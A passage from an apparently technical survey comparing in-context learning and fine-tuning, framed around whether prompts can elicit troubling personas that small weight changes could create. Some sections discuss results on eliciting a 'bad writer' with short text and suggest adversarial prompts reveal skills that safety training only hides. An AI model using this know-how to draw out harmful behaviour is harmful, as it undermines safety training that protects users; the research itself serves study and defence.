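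### From number pairs to natural text

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected to drawing conclusions about language models from the regression results. Those results show what a transformer can learn to do, but not necessarily what it learns from ordinary text. A regression model trains on thousands of prompts just like the test, so it only has to be good at learning from examples. A language model trains on web pages and books, and its ability to learn from examples emerges as a by-product.

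They also compared the hand-built weights with real ones. At the size of LLaMA-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, the construction's key and query matrices would be more than 99.99 per cent zeros, and the real matrices are far denser. This objection seems fairly weak, because von Oswald and colleagues require only that certain products of matrices match, and dense matrices can have a sparse product. Two other objections are harder to answer. The construction builds the number of examples into the weights, whereas a real prompt can contain any number. And in GPT-J, another open model, the ability to classify news from examples stayed steady over a stretch of training while the weights kept changing, so the mechanism can't depend on one exact setting of the weights.

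Another argument is that if two learning procedures are equivalent, reordering the examples must affect both in the same way. Standard gradient descent adds up the errors on all the examples before it takes a step, so their order makes no difference. In the worked example, 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 and 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 both equal 10. Language models are sensitive to order, which Shen and colleagues confirmed by giving LLaMA-7B eight news examples in ten different orders.

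Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent can take the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues had done, and then order does matter. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, offers some theoretical support. It reports that a linear-attention model that reads from left to right carries out an online form of gradient descent, which may never settle on the best answer. Shen and colleagues had already tested two training methods that can depend on order, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, and found in-context learning significantly more sensitive to order than either. But the sensitivity of these methods also depends on the step size and the number of passes through the data. The order argument therefore rules out gradient descent on all the examples at once and counts against the usual training methods, but it doesn't exclude every variant of gradient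 descent.

The most direct evidence comes from comparing fine-tuning and in-context learning on the same model. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on up to eight examples for 200 passes, changing either all the weights or one matrix in a single layer. They then compared its ten most likely next tokens with those of the original model when given the examples in its prompt. The two lists overlapped less than the original model's lists for two different orderings of the same prompt. Fine-tuning also needed much more data. It reached 42 per cent accuracy on news topics with eight examples and 69 per cent with 512, roughly what the original model achieved with a few examples in its prompt.

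They suggest that the model uses the examples partly to recognise a task it already knows. Dherin and colleagues cite a 2022 result that also suggests this: giving the examples random labels does surprisingly little harm. Random labels would do much more harm to a learner that fits a rule by least squares. But Shen and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the gradient-descent account. They could test only a few of the possible subsets of weights, and they call the equivalence "an open hypothesis".

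### Putting the softmax back

Since then, theorists have removed some of the simplifications. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, studied classification with ordinary softmax attention. Their model saw labelled points on a sphere and had to label a new one. They proved that a single attention layer can compute

score for a class = step size × sum of k(example, new point) over the examples in that class

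where k is a measure of similarity that falls off quickly with distance. This is one step of kernel gradient descent, which means gradient descent on a linear model whose inputs have first passed through a fixed non-linear transformation. Softmax also divides by the total similarity, and the authors interpret this as a step size that adapts to the context. The one-layer models they trained mostly gave nearly the same predictions as this formula. Some runs ended up with a different strategy, attending to the most distant examples and ruling out their labels.

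The formula also has a much simpler description as a vote in which similar examples count for more. One gradient step from a starting weight of zero is always a weighted sum over the examples, because there is no earlier prediction to correct. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) reports a similar ambiguity in its experiments, where in-context learning resembled both gradient descent and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the closest examples. The two accounts differ from the second step on, when gradient descent starts correcting the errors left by the first.

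In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, Zhang and Cao (2026) constructed multi-layer softmax transformers to find a line or plane that separates two classes of points. Each layer carries out exactly one step of normalized gradient descent. The match is exact because the loss they use grows exponentially as an example gets further onto the wrong side. Each example influences the update in proportion to its loss. Dividing each example's loss by the total loss gives weights that add up to one, and softmax computes exactly those weights.

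They also proved that training can find such a layer if a "teacher" supplies the result of one gradient step on each problem. The full model then applies the trained layer repeatedly. This answers the complaint that the theory works only without softmax, but not the one about natural text, because language models have no such teacher.

Much of the newest theory still uses the simpler setting. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (November 2026) replaces softmax with linear attention and studies linear regression. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) extends the idea to contexts that contain a model's earlier answers, each with a numerical reward, which is closer to how people use chatbots. It also notes that linear attention makes the theory cleaner, while practical models use softmax.

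Research on language models themselves has favoured a different mechanism. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes work showing that a few attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. It cites a comparison by Yin and Steinhardt in which larger models relied mainly on these heads to learn from a few examples. These results fit the idea that examples help a model identify a familiar task, but they do not show how the model computes the vector.

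The claim that trained models learn from examples by gradient descent is well established for single linear-attention layers trained on regression, and fairly well established for single softmax layers trained on artificial classification problems. Deeper regression models seem to use improved variants of gradient descent or to reach the exact solution by another method. For models trained on ordinary text, the main tests used models with up to 7 billion weights and found either weak similarities to gradient descent or clear differences from it. None of this work shows that a chat model of the size companies now deploy learns from its context by gradient descent. Outsiders couldn't repeat most of these tests on a closed service, because they would need the model's internal vectors and a copy they could fine-tune.

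## Which weight changes a prompt can imitate

The weight patch turns a text into a change to the weights, but the safety argument depends on finding a text that imitates a given change to the weights. If a small amount of fine-tuning gives a model a troubling character, can a user of the original, closed model bring out the same character with the right prompt?

In the layer with two-number vectors, where W = [[1, 2], [0, 1]], the patch [[2, 0], [1, 0]] changed the result for the query (1, 0) but not for the query (0, 1). To imitate this patch, a text has to move the first query's attention output from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and leave the second query's at (0, 1). Suppose the text is a single word. Attention output is a weighted average of the tokens' values, so if the word receives half of the first query's attention, its value has to be (1, 2), and the vocabulary may contain no such word. The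 word would also have to receive no attention from the second query, but softmax gives every token at least a small share. A single word can therefore match this patch only approximately.

### Two reachable sets

In control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems such as aircraft, a system's reachable set is everything that some allowed input can make it do. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to language models. They fix a piece of text, such as the start of a sentence, and call an output reachable if some prompt placed before that text makes the model produce it. Limiting the prompt to k tokens gives a smaller set, which can grow as k rises.

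A persona shows in a model's answers to many questions after the same prompt. So let P(k) be the set of answer patterns that a fixed model can produce after some prompt of at most k tokens, and let W(r) be the set it can produce without a prompt after a weight change of rank at most r. The safety argument holds only if the troubling patterns in W(r) are also in P(k), for a prompt length k that people can actually type or upload.

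Counting bits gives a rough comparison between the number of possible prompts and the number of possible weight updates. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each token carries about 15 bits. A rank-1 update to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 8,192 numbers, or about 131,000 bits at 16 bits per number. Prompts must therefore be about 8,800 tokens long for there to be as many possible prompts as updates. Both counts are upper limits on the number of distinct effects, because many prompts have the same effect and so do many updates.

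Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, give the example of a model with a vocabulary of three words, where the prompt, the question and the reply are each one word long. There are 27 ways to assign a reply to each question but only three possible prompts, so prompting can't produce most of the 27.

Much of the theory avoids this limit by using "prompts" that are not text. A soft prompt replaces the vectors of the first few tokens with any numbers the engineer chooses. A prefix does this at every layer of the model. Petrov and colleagues show that, in a transformer designed for the purpose, one freely chosen vector can select any of the 27 patterns. Engineers find these vectors by gradient descent, which, as Dingler (2026) points out in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, requires access to a model's internals that API customers usually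 lack. Every text corresponds to some soft prompt and every soft prompt to some prefix, but the reverse is false. Text therefore has every limit proved for prefixes of the same length, but may lack some of the abilities proved for them.

### Real text on trained models

Bhargava and colleagues tested ordinary tokens on three trained models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. They took passages from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make the model rank a chosen token as the most likely to come next. They found one at least 97 per cent of the time when the chosen token was the one that actually followed the passage, and at least 85 per cent of the time when it was among the 75 tokens the model had ranked most likely. Prompts of four tokens or fewer were enough for some of the tokens the model had ranked least likely.

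These figures are lower limits, since a search can miss a prompt that exists. They also show that a prompt can sometimes elicit a low-probability output. But each target was a single token with its own prompt, and getting a model to say one unlikely word is much easier than getting it to answer a thousand questions in character. The prompts didn't have to make sense, and the best search methods use the model's gradients, which users of a closed service can't compute.

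The main existence result for whole behaviours comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat the model as a mixture of two writers:

model = α × bad writer + (1 − α) × good writer

Here α is the share of the bad writer before any prompt. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and assume that the bad writer's average score stays below some negative number whatever text comes first. They also assume that the two writers remain distinguishable. On average, each further sentence by the bad writer has to favour the bad writer over the good one by at least an amount β, measured on a logarithmic scale. If all this holds, there is a text that brings the model's average score to within ε of the bad writer's limit, and its length in sentences is

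(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) / β

If the bad writer has a share of one in a million, ε is 0.01 and β is 5 (the low end of the range Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models), the formula gives about four sentences. If the share is a thousand times smaller, one in a billion, it gives a little over five, an increase of less than a sentence and a half.

This theorem concerns real text and can apply to a trained model, so it is much closer to what the safety argument needs than the results on free vectors. Its weak point is the mixture. A language model gives almost any sentence some probability above zero, so the condition that α is positive is easy to satisfy. It is much harder to know whether a model contains a component that keeps behaving badly after every possible text. Wolf and colleagues say there is no natural way to extract such components from a real model, and their experiments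 used fine-tuned copies as stand-ins. The theorem also does not cover a component that fine-tuning creates from scratch, because that component had no share in the original mixture.

### Prompts that are too short or too long

Getting particular answers from a prompt is harder than getting a generally bad tone. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study prompts made of real tokens, where the same prompt must work for every question in a set and its length is at most some fixed power of the length of the answers, such as its square. They prove that for some sets of questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers with such prompts. This holds even for a transformer designed specifically for those questions.

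This is because the prompt, the question and the answer share a fixed amount of attention. When the prompt is very long, the question gets a tiny share, and the model gives nearly the same answer to any two questions with the same length and last token. When the prompt is very short, the prompt's share shrinks as the answer grows, so it hardly changes the average probability per token of a given long answer. Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, at least in some transformers.

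The result for short prompts offers weaker protection than it may seem to, because it compares how likely one particular long answer is with and without the prompt, and the model predicts most of that answer's tokens with the earlier part of the answer already in context. A short prompt could still change the first sentence the model writes, and the model would then continue from that sentence. The result for long prompts doesn't specify a threshold length, which for a real model could be far longer than anything people paste into a chat.

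Yu and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. A proposed prompt is easy to check, but no known method can settle the question quickly for every model and task, and most computer scientists think that none exists. This result concerns the worst case, and the proof uses a specially built transformer. Searches like those by Bhargava and colleagues often succeed in practice. But those successes don't help a developer show that no prompt brings out a certain behaviour, because a failed search doesn't rule out such a prompt.

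### What a prefix leaves unchanged

Petrov and colleagues found a limit that applies even to free vectors. Suppose the token "tomato" gives 60 per cent of its attention to "salad", 30 per cent to "bowl" and 10 per cent to "the". A prefix that takes half the attention leaves 30, 15 and 5 per cent. "Salad" still gets twice as much as "bowl", and no prefix can change that ratio within the same layer. The layer's output becomes

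new output = s × v + (1 − s) × old output

where s is the share of attention that the prefix takes and v is the prefix's value. The text that follows affects s but not v, so a prefix of one vector can only pull the output towards a fixed point. Longer prefixes offer more directions to pull in. Fine-tuning can change the attention ratios themselves.

They trained a one-layer transformer to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91 per cent accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85 per cent accuracy. A one-vector prefix scored 0 per cent on the descending task, because the model kept attending to the smallest digits first. They trained another small model on four tasks at once: sorting in either direction, and adding one or two to every digit. Without any hint, it guessed among the four, but a one-vector prefix could make it perform any of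 them with at least 90 per cent accuracy. A prefix could also make a deeper model combine two tasks it had learned, sorting and then adding one, with 93 per cent accuracy.

The restriction on attention ratios is exact only within one layer. A prefix changes the first layer's output, which alters attention in the second. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes how much the restriction matters. It reports that prefixes changed attention patterns in real language models considerably and still performed badly, so something else must explain the poor performance. Petrov and colleagues leave open how far their limits apply to large models. An early abstract of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* called prefixes "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, and the later abstract replaced "strictly" with "potentially".

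Another limit, unrelated to attention ratios, is that a prompt may be unable to restrict a model to the possibilities a new task allows. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) considers a model trained to predict flips of coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The new task uses only two coins, for example ones that land heads 20 and 80 per cent of the time. After ten heads in a row, an ideal predictor for the new task puts the chance of another head at almost exactly 80 per cent, while one that allows for every bias puts it at 92 per cent. Adding some balanced flips to the prompt lowers the second figure, but it also makes the model too slow to react to the first few heads. No sequence of flips can convey that only these two coins are possible. Soft prompts improved the model's predictions without removing the limit, whereas changing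 the weights allows more flexible adaptation.

*Skill Neologisms* (2026) gives an informal rule that follows from such work, which is that the new task must not be too different from what the model saw in its original training. This rule is not very reassuring about personas. Ordinary training text is full of unpleasant characters, so bringing one out may be more like selecting one of the four known tasks than like learning to sort backwards. Petrov and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from adversarial prompts, which are designed to make a model misbehave. If prompts can't teach a model new skills, the success of these attacks suggests that safety training hides old skills without removing them.

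### Universal prompts in models built for them

A few months later, the same researchers published a seemingly opposite result. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that a prefix on a single attention head can approximate any continuous function. For functions from one sequence to another, the transformer needs a number of layers proportional to the sequence length. The paper also bounds the prefix length needed for a given accuracy.

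The two results are compatible. Petrov and colleagues explain in a footnote to the 2023 paper that some weights give a transformer this power, and that such a transformer never needs to change its attention ratios. Nothing guarantees that training on ordinary text produces those weights. Other weights can lack the power altogether. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) shows that a single-layer transformer can be unable to memorise certain sets of examples, however long the soft prompt is.

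Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, go further and do without training. They prove that one attention layer with random weights can approximate any reasonably smooth function, given the right soft prompt. The prompt's vectors store the function as points, and the layer computes a weighted average of the points near the input. A random layer has no hidden personas for a prompt to bring out, so any troubling behaviour would be in the vectors.

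Hu and colleagues prove something similar for algorithms, in work first released in August 2025. According to *DeepThink* (2026), they build an attention model with fixed weights that can approximately carry out any algorithm from a list chosen in advance, and the prompt determines which one. The prompt must be long enough to encode the algorithm's parameters as numbers in the token vectors. They choose the kind of algorithm, the accuracy and the maximum number of chained steps before fixing the weights. *In-Context Universal Approximation, Compositional Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation* describes such prompts as programs and the transformer as the interpreter that runs them. A deployed chat model may have learned to work partly like this, but these proofs concern models that mathematicians designed to do so, with inputs no chat user can supply.

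### A weight edit turned into a "steering prompt"

In *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes*, Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar (2026) report a conversion from a weight change to a prompt, which is the direction the safety argument requires. Their method improves a model on a task by deleting the less important components of one of its weight matrices. This changes the matrix by ΔW and so shifts the layer's output for an input x by ΔWx. They average this shift over all the tokens in a set of sample texts and call the result a steering prompt. The original model, with its weights unchanged, adds this average to the layer's output at every token.

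They tried this on RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, using a test that involves identifying a person's profession from a short biography. The original model scored 64.5 per cent, the edited one 71.9 per cent and the one with the steering prompt about 72 per cent. So for this task, nearly all the benefit came from a constant shift.

The steering prompt is a vector added inside the model, not text. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) calls this kind of intervention activation addition. Mazzawi and colleagues arrived at a similar average shift by starting from an instruction rather than a weight change. Turning the weight change into text would require finding tokens whose effect on attention produces the required shift, which Huang and colleagues don't attempt. A user of a closed service couldn't apply their vector. One classification task on one small model is also weak evidence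 that an average shift can replace a weight change whose effect varies from question to question.

### One candidate on each side

None of these results shows that P(k) contains W(r), or that W(r) contains P(k), for a chat model with realistic limits on length and rank. Some behaviours plausibly belong to only one of the two sets.

The best candidate for a task that a weight change can teach but a prompt cannot is a small counting task from Petrov and colleagues. The model must replace each number in a list with how often it occurs, so that 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. A four-layer transformer trained on the four sorting and adding tasks learned to count with 92 per cent accuracy when given a rank-1 LoRA in its MLPs. A prefix of 12 vectors, with the same number of trainable parameters, scored 0 per cent. Since text is weaker than a prefix, 12 tokens of text would presumably do no better.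 However, the experiment shows only that training failed to find a good prefix. A longer one might work, and a large language model may already be able to count.

Suppose a user pastes in a table of 10,000 customers, each with a random eight-digit account number, and the model can then look up any of them. The account numbers alone contain about 266,000 bits, twice as much as the rank-1 update to one matrix can hold, so for most such tables no setting of that update can give all the right answers. A rank-3 update would have enough room in principle, but training may not be able to store the table in it correctly. The invented dictionary that Mazzawi and colleagues compressed into a patch had only 32 entries, and the patched model still got some of them wrong.

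## The same examples in the prompt and in training

Theory doesn't settle how much overlap there is between the behaviours that prompting and training can produce, but researchers can measure some of it by giving a model the same examples in a prompt and, separately, as training data. Most of these experiments use tasks with right answers, such as sorting, translating and recalling facts.

### Two numbers and two invented labels

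*Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a task small enough to test every possible question. Each input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the answer is one of two meaningless labels, "Baz" or "Rud". On a grid of all the pairs, a straight line separates the two labels, and the researchers set its angle. At 45 degrees, the task amounts to saying which number is larger.

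They gave Llama3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, up to 200 examples of each label. They put the examples in one copy's context and used SFT to train another copy on the same examples in the same order. For each number of examples, they restarted the fine-tuning from the original weights. They then asked for the label of each of the 10,000 pairs.

The two copies reached similar accuracy at a similar speed but made different mistakes. The copy with examples in its context tended to reuse a label whenever a number came up again. If (12, 57) was "Baz", it leaned towards "Baz" for (12, 80) as well. It also leaned towards comparing the two numbers, so the line that best fitted its answers was too steep when the true line was at 30 degrees and too shallow when it was at 60 degrees. Fine-tuning produced a weaker pull towards the diagonal. Confavreux and colleagues think these habits come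 from the model's original training, and that in-context learning inherits them more strongly.

The order of the examples could even override their content. When the labels in the context strictly alternated, the model continued the pattern and gave the first label to every new pair, including pairs that the context had just shown with the second label. This happened in all ten sets of examples the researchers tried, while a pattern that repeated only every eight examples had little or no effect. Ordinary fine-tuning usually presents each example as a separate text, so the model has no such pattern to continue.

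The two copies also differed internally. The researchers recorded the last token's vector at every layer for all 10,000 inputs and measured how similar these vectors were to one another. In the early layers, the results were much the same for both copies. By the middle layers, the fine-tuned copy's vectors clustered around two opposite directions, one for each label, while the vectors from the copy with examples in context still reflected much more of the variety in the inputs. LoRA reduced the clustering, but its vectors still resembled those from full fine-tuning far more than those from in-context learning.

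Qwen3-8B and two larger Gemma models also reused labels and compared numbers, and both patterns appeared more weakly in a version of the task with adjectives running from "abysmal" to "amazing". The bunching also appeared in Qwen3-8B. Confavreux and colleagues observed the internal differences alongside the different mistakes, but didn't show that the differences cause the mistakes. They conclude that in-context learning in models of this size looks more like inference from the model's existing priors than like literal gradient descent.

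### Sixteen word pairs

Skianis and Likas, who ran the test of a fixed rank-1 patch described earlier, also ran a broader comparison on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights. For each of six simple tasks, they gave the model 16 pairs, such as "Uruguay" and "Montevideo", either in context or through one of four kinds of training. The first was gradient descent on all the weights with Adam, a standard training method. The other three were a trained rank-1 update to a single MLP matrix, LoRA, and context distillation, which trains a model to imitate its own answers to a prompt. The figures are the percentages of new questions each version answered correctly, averaged over three sets of examples.

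| Task | Examples in context | Adam, all weights | LoRA | Trained rank-1 | Context distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 93.6 | 90.5 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 90.0 |
| Capital cities | 97.0 | 88.6 | 88.0 | 87.4 | 88.3 |
| Past tenses | 93.8 | 93.5 | 93.3 | 92.5 | 91.9 |
| English into French | 86.8 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 73.6 | 79.1 |
| Doubling a number | 80.6 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| Adding seven | 83.9 | 67.4 | 81.7 | 86.3 | 79.2 |
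| Mean | 89.3 | 86.5 | 87.9 | 88.2 | 88.0 |

The means are close partly because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Training was much better at doubling numbers, and the prompt was better at capitals and French. On seven mostly harder tasks with a 7-billion-weight model, the prompt averaged about 85 per cent and LoRA about 77, though Skianis and Likas tried only one set of examples on these tasks. The prompt was much better at counting the letters in a word (86 per cent against 53), while LoRA was better at naming a word's last letter.

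The trained versions of the small model gave the same answer as the prompted one on 81 to 83 per cent of questions. Accuracy alone explains most of this agreement, as it did for the overlap that Dai and colleagues reported. At the accuracies in the table, two models with unrelated mistakes would both be right on 77 to 79 per cent of questions. The mistakes are more informative, and the trained versions repeated only 13 to 18 per cent of the prompted model's wrong answers.

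Skianis and Likas also compared how the examples and the training moved the model's internal vectors. After the last layer, the two shifts pointed in fairly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.82 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Averaged over all the layers the training affected, the similarity was only 0.41 to 0.54. A moderate similarity in direction doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. The fixed patch computed from the formula scored 0.39 on this average, almost as much as training all the weights with Adam, but got only about 13 per cent of answers right.

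The patch's rank can't explain its failure, because a trained rank-1 update reached 88.2 per cent. Skianis and Likas warn that a better implementation of the formula might outperform theirs. They also had frontier models such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra edit the small model's weights directly, without gradient descent. In most of these runs, the editing model measured the average internal shift that the examples caused and wrote it into the weights, usually so that it took effect only in prompts with the right format. Completed edits by the four editing models averaged between 88 and 93 per cent, although several of the models added examples of their own. For simple word tasks, a nearly constant shift in the right place can therefore produce most of the examples' effect.

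The prompted and trained models differed most clearly when the researchers changed the wording of the questions. The training questions began with "Input" and asked for an "Output". When the researchers switched to a question-and-answer format, the prompted model still got 89 per cent right, while the trained models fell to between 48 and 62 per cent. Over five other unfamiliar wordings, the prompted model averaged 80 per cent and the trained models 17 to 30 per cent. This second comparison favours the prompted model, though, because the researchers rewrote the examples in its prompt to match the new wordings but gave the trained models no matching examples.

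Training also lowered accuracy on other tasks. When Skianis and Likas gave the trained models 16 examples of one of the other five tasks, accuracy was 7 to 13 points lower on average than the original model's.

### Training a model to act as if it had read the prompt

Context distillation is the closest practical counterpart to a weight patch for a whole prompt. The method goes back to Askell and colleagues in 2021, and the Cortex system described earlier is a recent version. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines the usual form, in which the same model is both the teacher, which is given the prompt, and the student, which is not. The training data are the model's own responses to the prompt, so nobody has to write example answers.

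On some tasks the student does better than the teacher, which should not happen if prompts and weight changes are fully interchangeable. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) had the student write its own answers and corrected them, token by token, towards what the teacher was more likely to write. On a test of recognising harmful content, a Llama model with 3 billion weights scored 30.7 per cent without a prompt, 69.5 per cent with an optimised prompt, and 83.1 per cent after distillation, without the prompt. On medical questions, a Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 68.4 per cent without a prompt, 72.2 per cent with one, and 76.7 per cent after distillation. The ranking was the same on mathematics problems and simple text games.

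This result helps anyone who wants to avoid paying for a long prompt, but it also means that the student has not simply copied the teacher. One likely reason is that the student is trained on many questions from the task. The objective that Ye and colleagues used also trains the student to concentrate its probability on the teacher's most likely answers, whereas the teacher spreads its probability over more answers.

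Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, distilled prompts into models in 14 combinations of model and task, then gave the trained models the original prompts again. In 8 of the 14 combinations, adding the prompt back lowered accuracy, and it often overturned answers that had been right without it. In some of the others the prompt still helped, which suggests that the model had not fully absorbed it.

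Wang and colleagues attribute this to the usual training objective, which compares the student with the teacher only when the student has no prompt, and so doesn't control how the student responds to one. When they added a penalty for changing the answer once the prompt returns, the share of right answers that the prompt overturned fell by 7.2 points on average. This matters for chat services because every conversation keeps adding text, and two models that answer bare questions alike may still react differently to the next piece of text.

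### Recalling facts and learning rules

The examples so far show a model how to do a task. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) instead taught Gemini 1.5 Flash new facts, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and asked questions that required it to rearrange those facts.

In one test, the model learned about invented celebrities from sentences that put the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". It then had to choose the name that matched a description. It was right nearly every time when it had all the training sentences in its context, but almost never after fine-tuning on them. The fine-tuned model always preferred other celebrities, whose names it had seen in training as the answer to a description.

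The advantage of context was smaller in other tests, though still clear for comparisons between nonsense things ("femp are more dangerous than glon") and strong for syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two statements. Another test used a larger body of made-up knowledge about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of their real names. Here fine-tuned models could reverse some facts, presumably because related facts supported the same conclusion. Context still did better on reversals and syllogisms. It helped very little when the model knew only which larger category something belonged to and had to work out everything else from that.

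Lampinen and colleagues put the training texts in the model's context, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and added these to the training data. Fine-tuning on the expanded data matched in-context learning on the questions about celebrities and beat it on several other tests. The original data already contained the answers, but ordinary fine-tuning hadn't made them usable in the reverse direction. Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini 1.5 Flash in their main experiments, although other researchers have found the failure to reverse facts in several models.

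Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, got a different result with artificial languages, each made up of strings of symbols that followed a fixed grammar. They tested whether 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, gave higher probability to new valid strings than to invalid ones that differed by a single edit. Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning in most models, and with enough examples, every fine-tuned model learned the language almost perfectly. In-context learning varied a lot between models and also depended on which symbols the language used, even when the grammar stayed the same. When the researchers changed some of the grammar's rules, both methods did about equally well, and both worked only on languages very close to the original.

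The two studies may have reached different results because a fact in the context stays available word for word, so attention can use it in either direction. A grammar has to be inferred from many examples, which may benefit from many small adjustments to the weights. But this explanation is incomplete, because in a preliminary test by Lampinen and colleagues, models also learned an invented mathematical procedure better from context than from training.

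Ghosh and colleagues blame much of the disagreement in earlier research on unfair comparisons. Some studies fine-tuned on the data for only one pass, and others used different models or numbers of examples for fine-tuning and in-context learning. In their experiments, they used the same data for both methods and picked the best settings for each. They also checked whether the same strings were easy or hard for both methods. With few examples they largely were, but the correlation tended to fall as the number of examples rose and both methods got better at the task.

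### From a few examples to thousands

Early models could process only a few thousand tokens, so prompts rarely held more than a few dozen examples. Longer contexts made "many-shot" prompts possible, and Agarwal and colleagues (2024) tested prompts with up to hundreds of examples. According to *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026), they found large gains on many tasks, sometimes enough to approach or match specialised systems. But on some tasks, performance did not rise steadily as the context grew. *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) cites this work as evidence that many-shot prompts can perform about as well as fine-tuning on the same number of examples.

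Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, tested this on versions of Llama-2 with 7 billion weights. Most of the tasks involved sorting short questions and requests into categories, such as 77 kinds of banking query. Going from 10 to 1,000 examples in context raised accuracy by 36.8 points on average. With relatively few examples, prompting usually beat LoRA, and on most tasks LoRA never caught up, even when trained on more examples than the context could hold. Full fine-tuning on far more examples gave the best results on most tasks. On the task with the most categories, 151, neither kind of fine-tuning beat prompting with the same number of examples. The fine-tuned copies had a separate output layer for choosing a category, which may need more data when there are many categories.

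Shuffling 1,000 examples changed fewer than half as many answers as shuffling 10. But grouping the examples by category hurt accuracy more as the prompt grew, lowering it by 25.7 points with 1,169 examples.

Bertsch and colleagues think that long prompts help mainly because the model can retrieve the examples most relevant to each question. Accuracy hardly changed when they stopped examples from attending to distant ones, as long as the question could still attend to every example. This fits the finding in *The Alchemy of Thought* that in-context learning was on average closer to a nearest-neighbour classifier than to logistic regression, a simple classifier trained by gradient descent. When the examples had little to do with the question, the language models beat both classifiers, probably because they could use what they had learned in training.

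Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, tested several open models using mathematics problems as examples. Accuracy rose at first as they added examples to the prompt, but then declined, with a sharp drop beyond 900 examples even in models built for very long contexts. Three examples in a prompt did as well as fine-tuning on 5,000, but the fine-tuned model kept improving with more data while the prompted model got worse.

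The two studies' results may differ because they used different tasks. A new banking query probably resembles some earlier query closely enough for the model to copy its category. Mathematics problems rarely share a solution, so hundreds of additional problems may mostly hinder the model. The three examples that worked well probably showed the model how to use skills it already had.

Combining fine-tuning with examples in the prompt can also help. Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, translated English into ten languages that have little training data. Examples in the prompt improved the translations even after fine-tuning, so training had not supplied everything the examples could.

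### Equivalence on tasks with right answers

These results support *same behaviour* only narrowly. Examples in the prompt and in training often lead to similar accuracy on familiar kinds of questions about a simple task, but they lead to different mistakes and to different results on new wordings, reversed facts and very long prompts. The evidence for *same internal state* is mixed, since the shifts at the top of one small model pointed in similar directions, but the vectors in Llama3-8B were arranged quite differently. The different mistakes and the effects of order count against *same learning algorithm*, at least if the algorithm is ordinary gradient descent on the weights. None of the accuracy comparisons test *same output by algebra*.

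Even the narrow claim may not apply to a model's character. When a question has one right answer, any two methods that succeed will agree. A model that has learned to name capitals will output "Montevideo" for Uruguay however it learned. But six friendly messages about overdue books don't determine how a model should reply to a reader who admits to stealing one. Many replies would fit the examples, so the reply also depends on the model's existing habits, and Confavreux and colleagues found that context and training draw on those habits to different degrees.

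A model's behavior can also change in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) reports a distillation study in which the teacher's context affected how much the student reasoned before answering. When this context included the model's own earlier reasoning, the student's reasoning grew longer during training and its accuracy was highest. Without that earlier reasoning, the student's reasoning shrank almost to nothing.

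Prompting and fine-tuning with the same examples may also produce more similar results for character than for capital cities or grammar. If a model can already play the character, a few examples in the prompt and a little fine-tuning might both select it, even if by different mechanisms. The character would then determine the answers that the examples leave open. Tests on word pairs can't show whether this happens, because a cruel model and a kind one would give the same past tense of "dance".

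## How behaviour shifts as examples accumulate

If a few examples can select a character that a model can already play, the number needed should depend on how likely the model was to play that character without them. The Bayesian account of in-context learning expresses this idea as a formula, treating the context as evidence about what kind of text the model is processing, and so about what should come next.

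### Working out what kind of text this is

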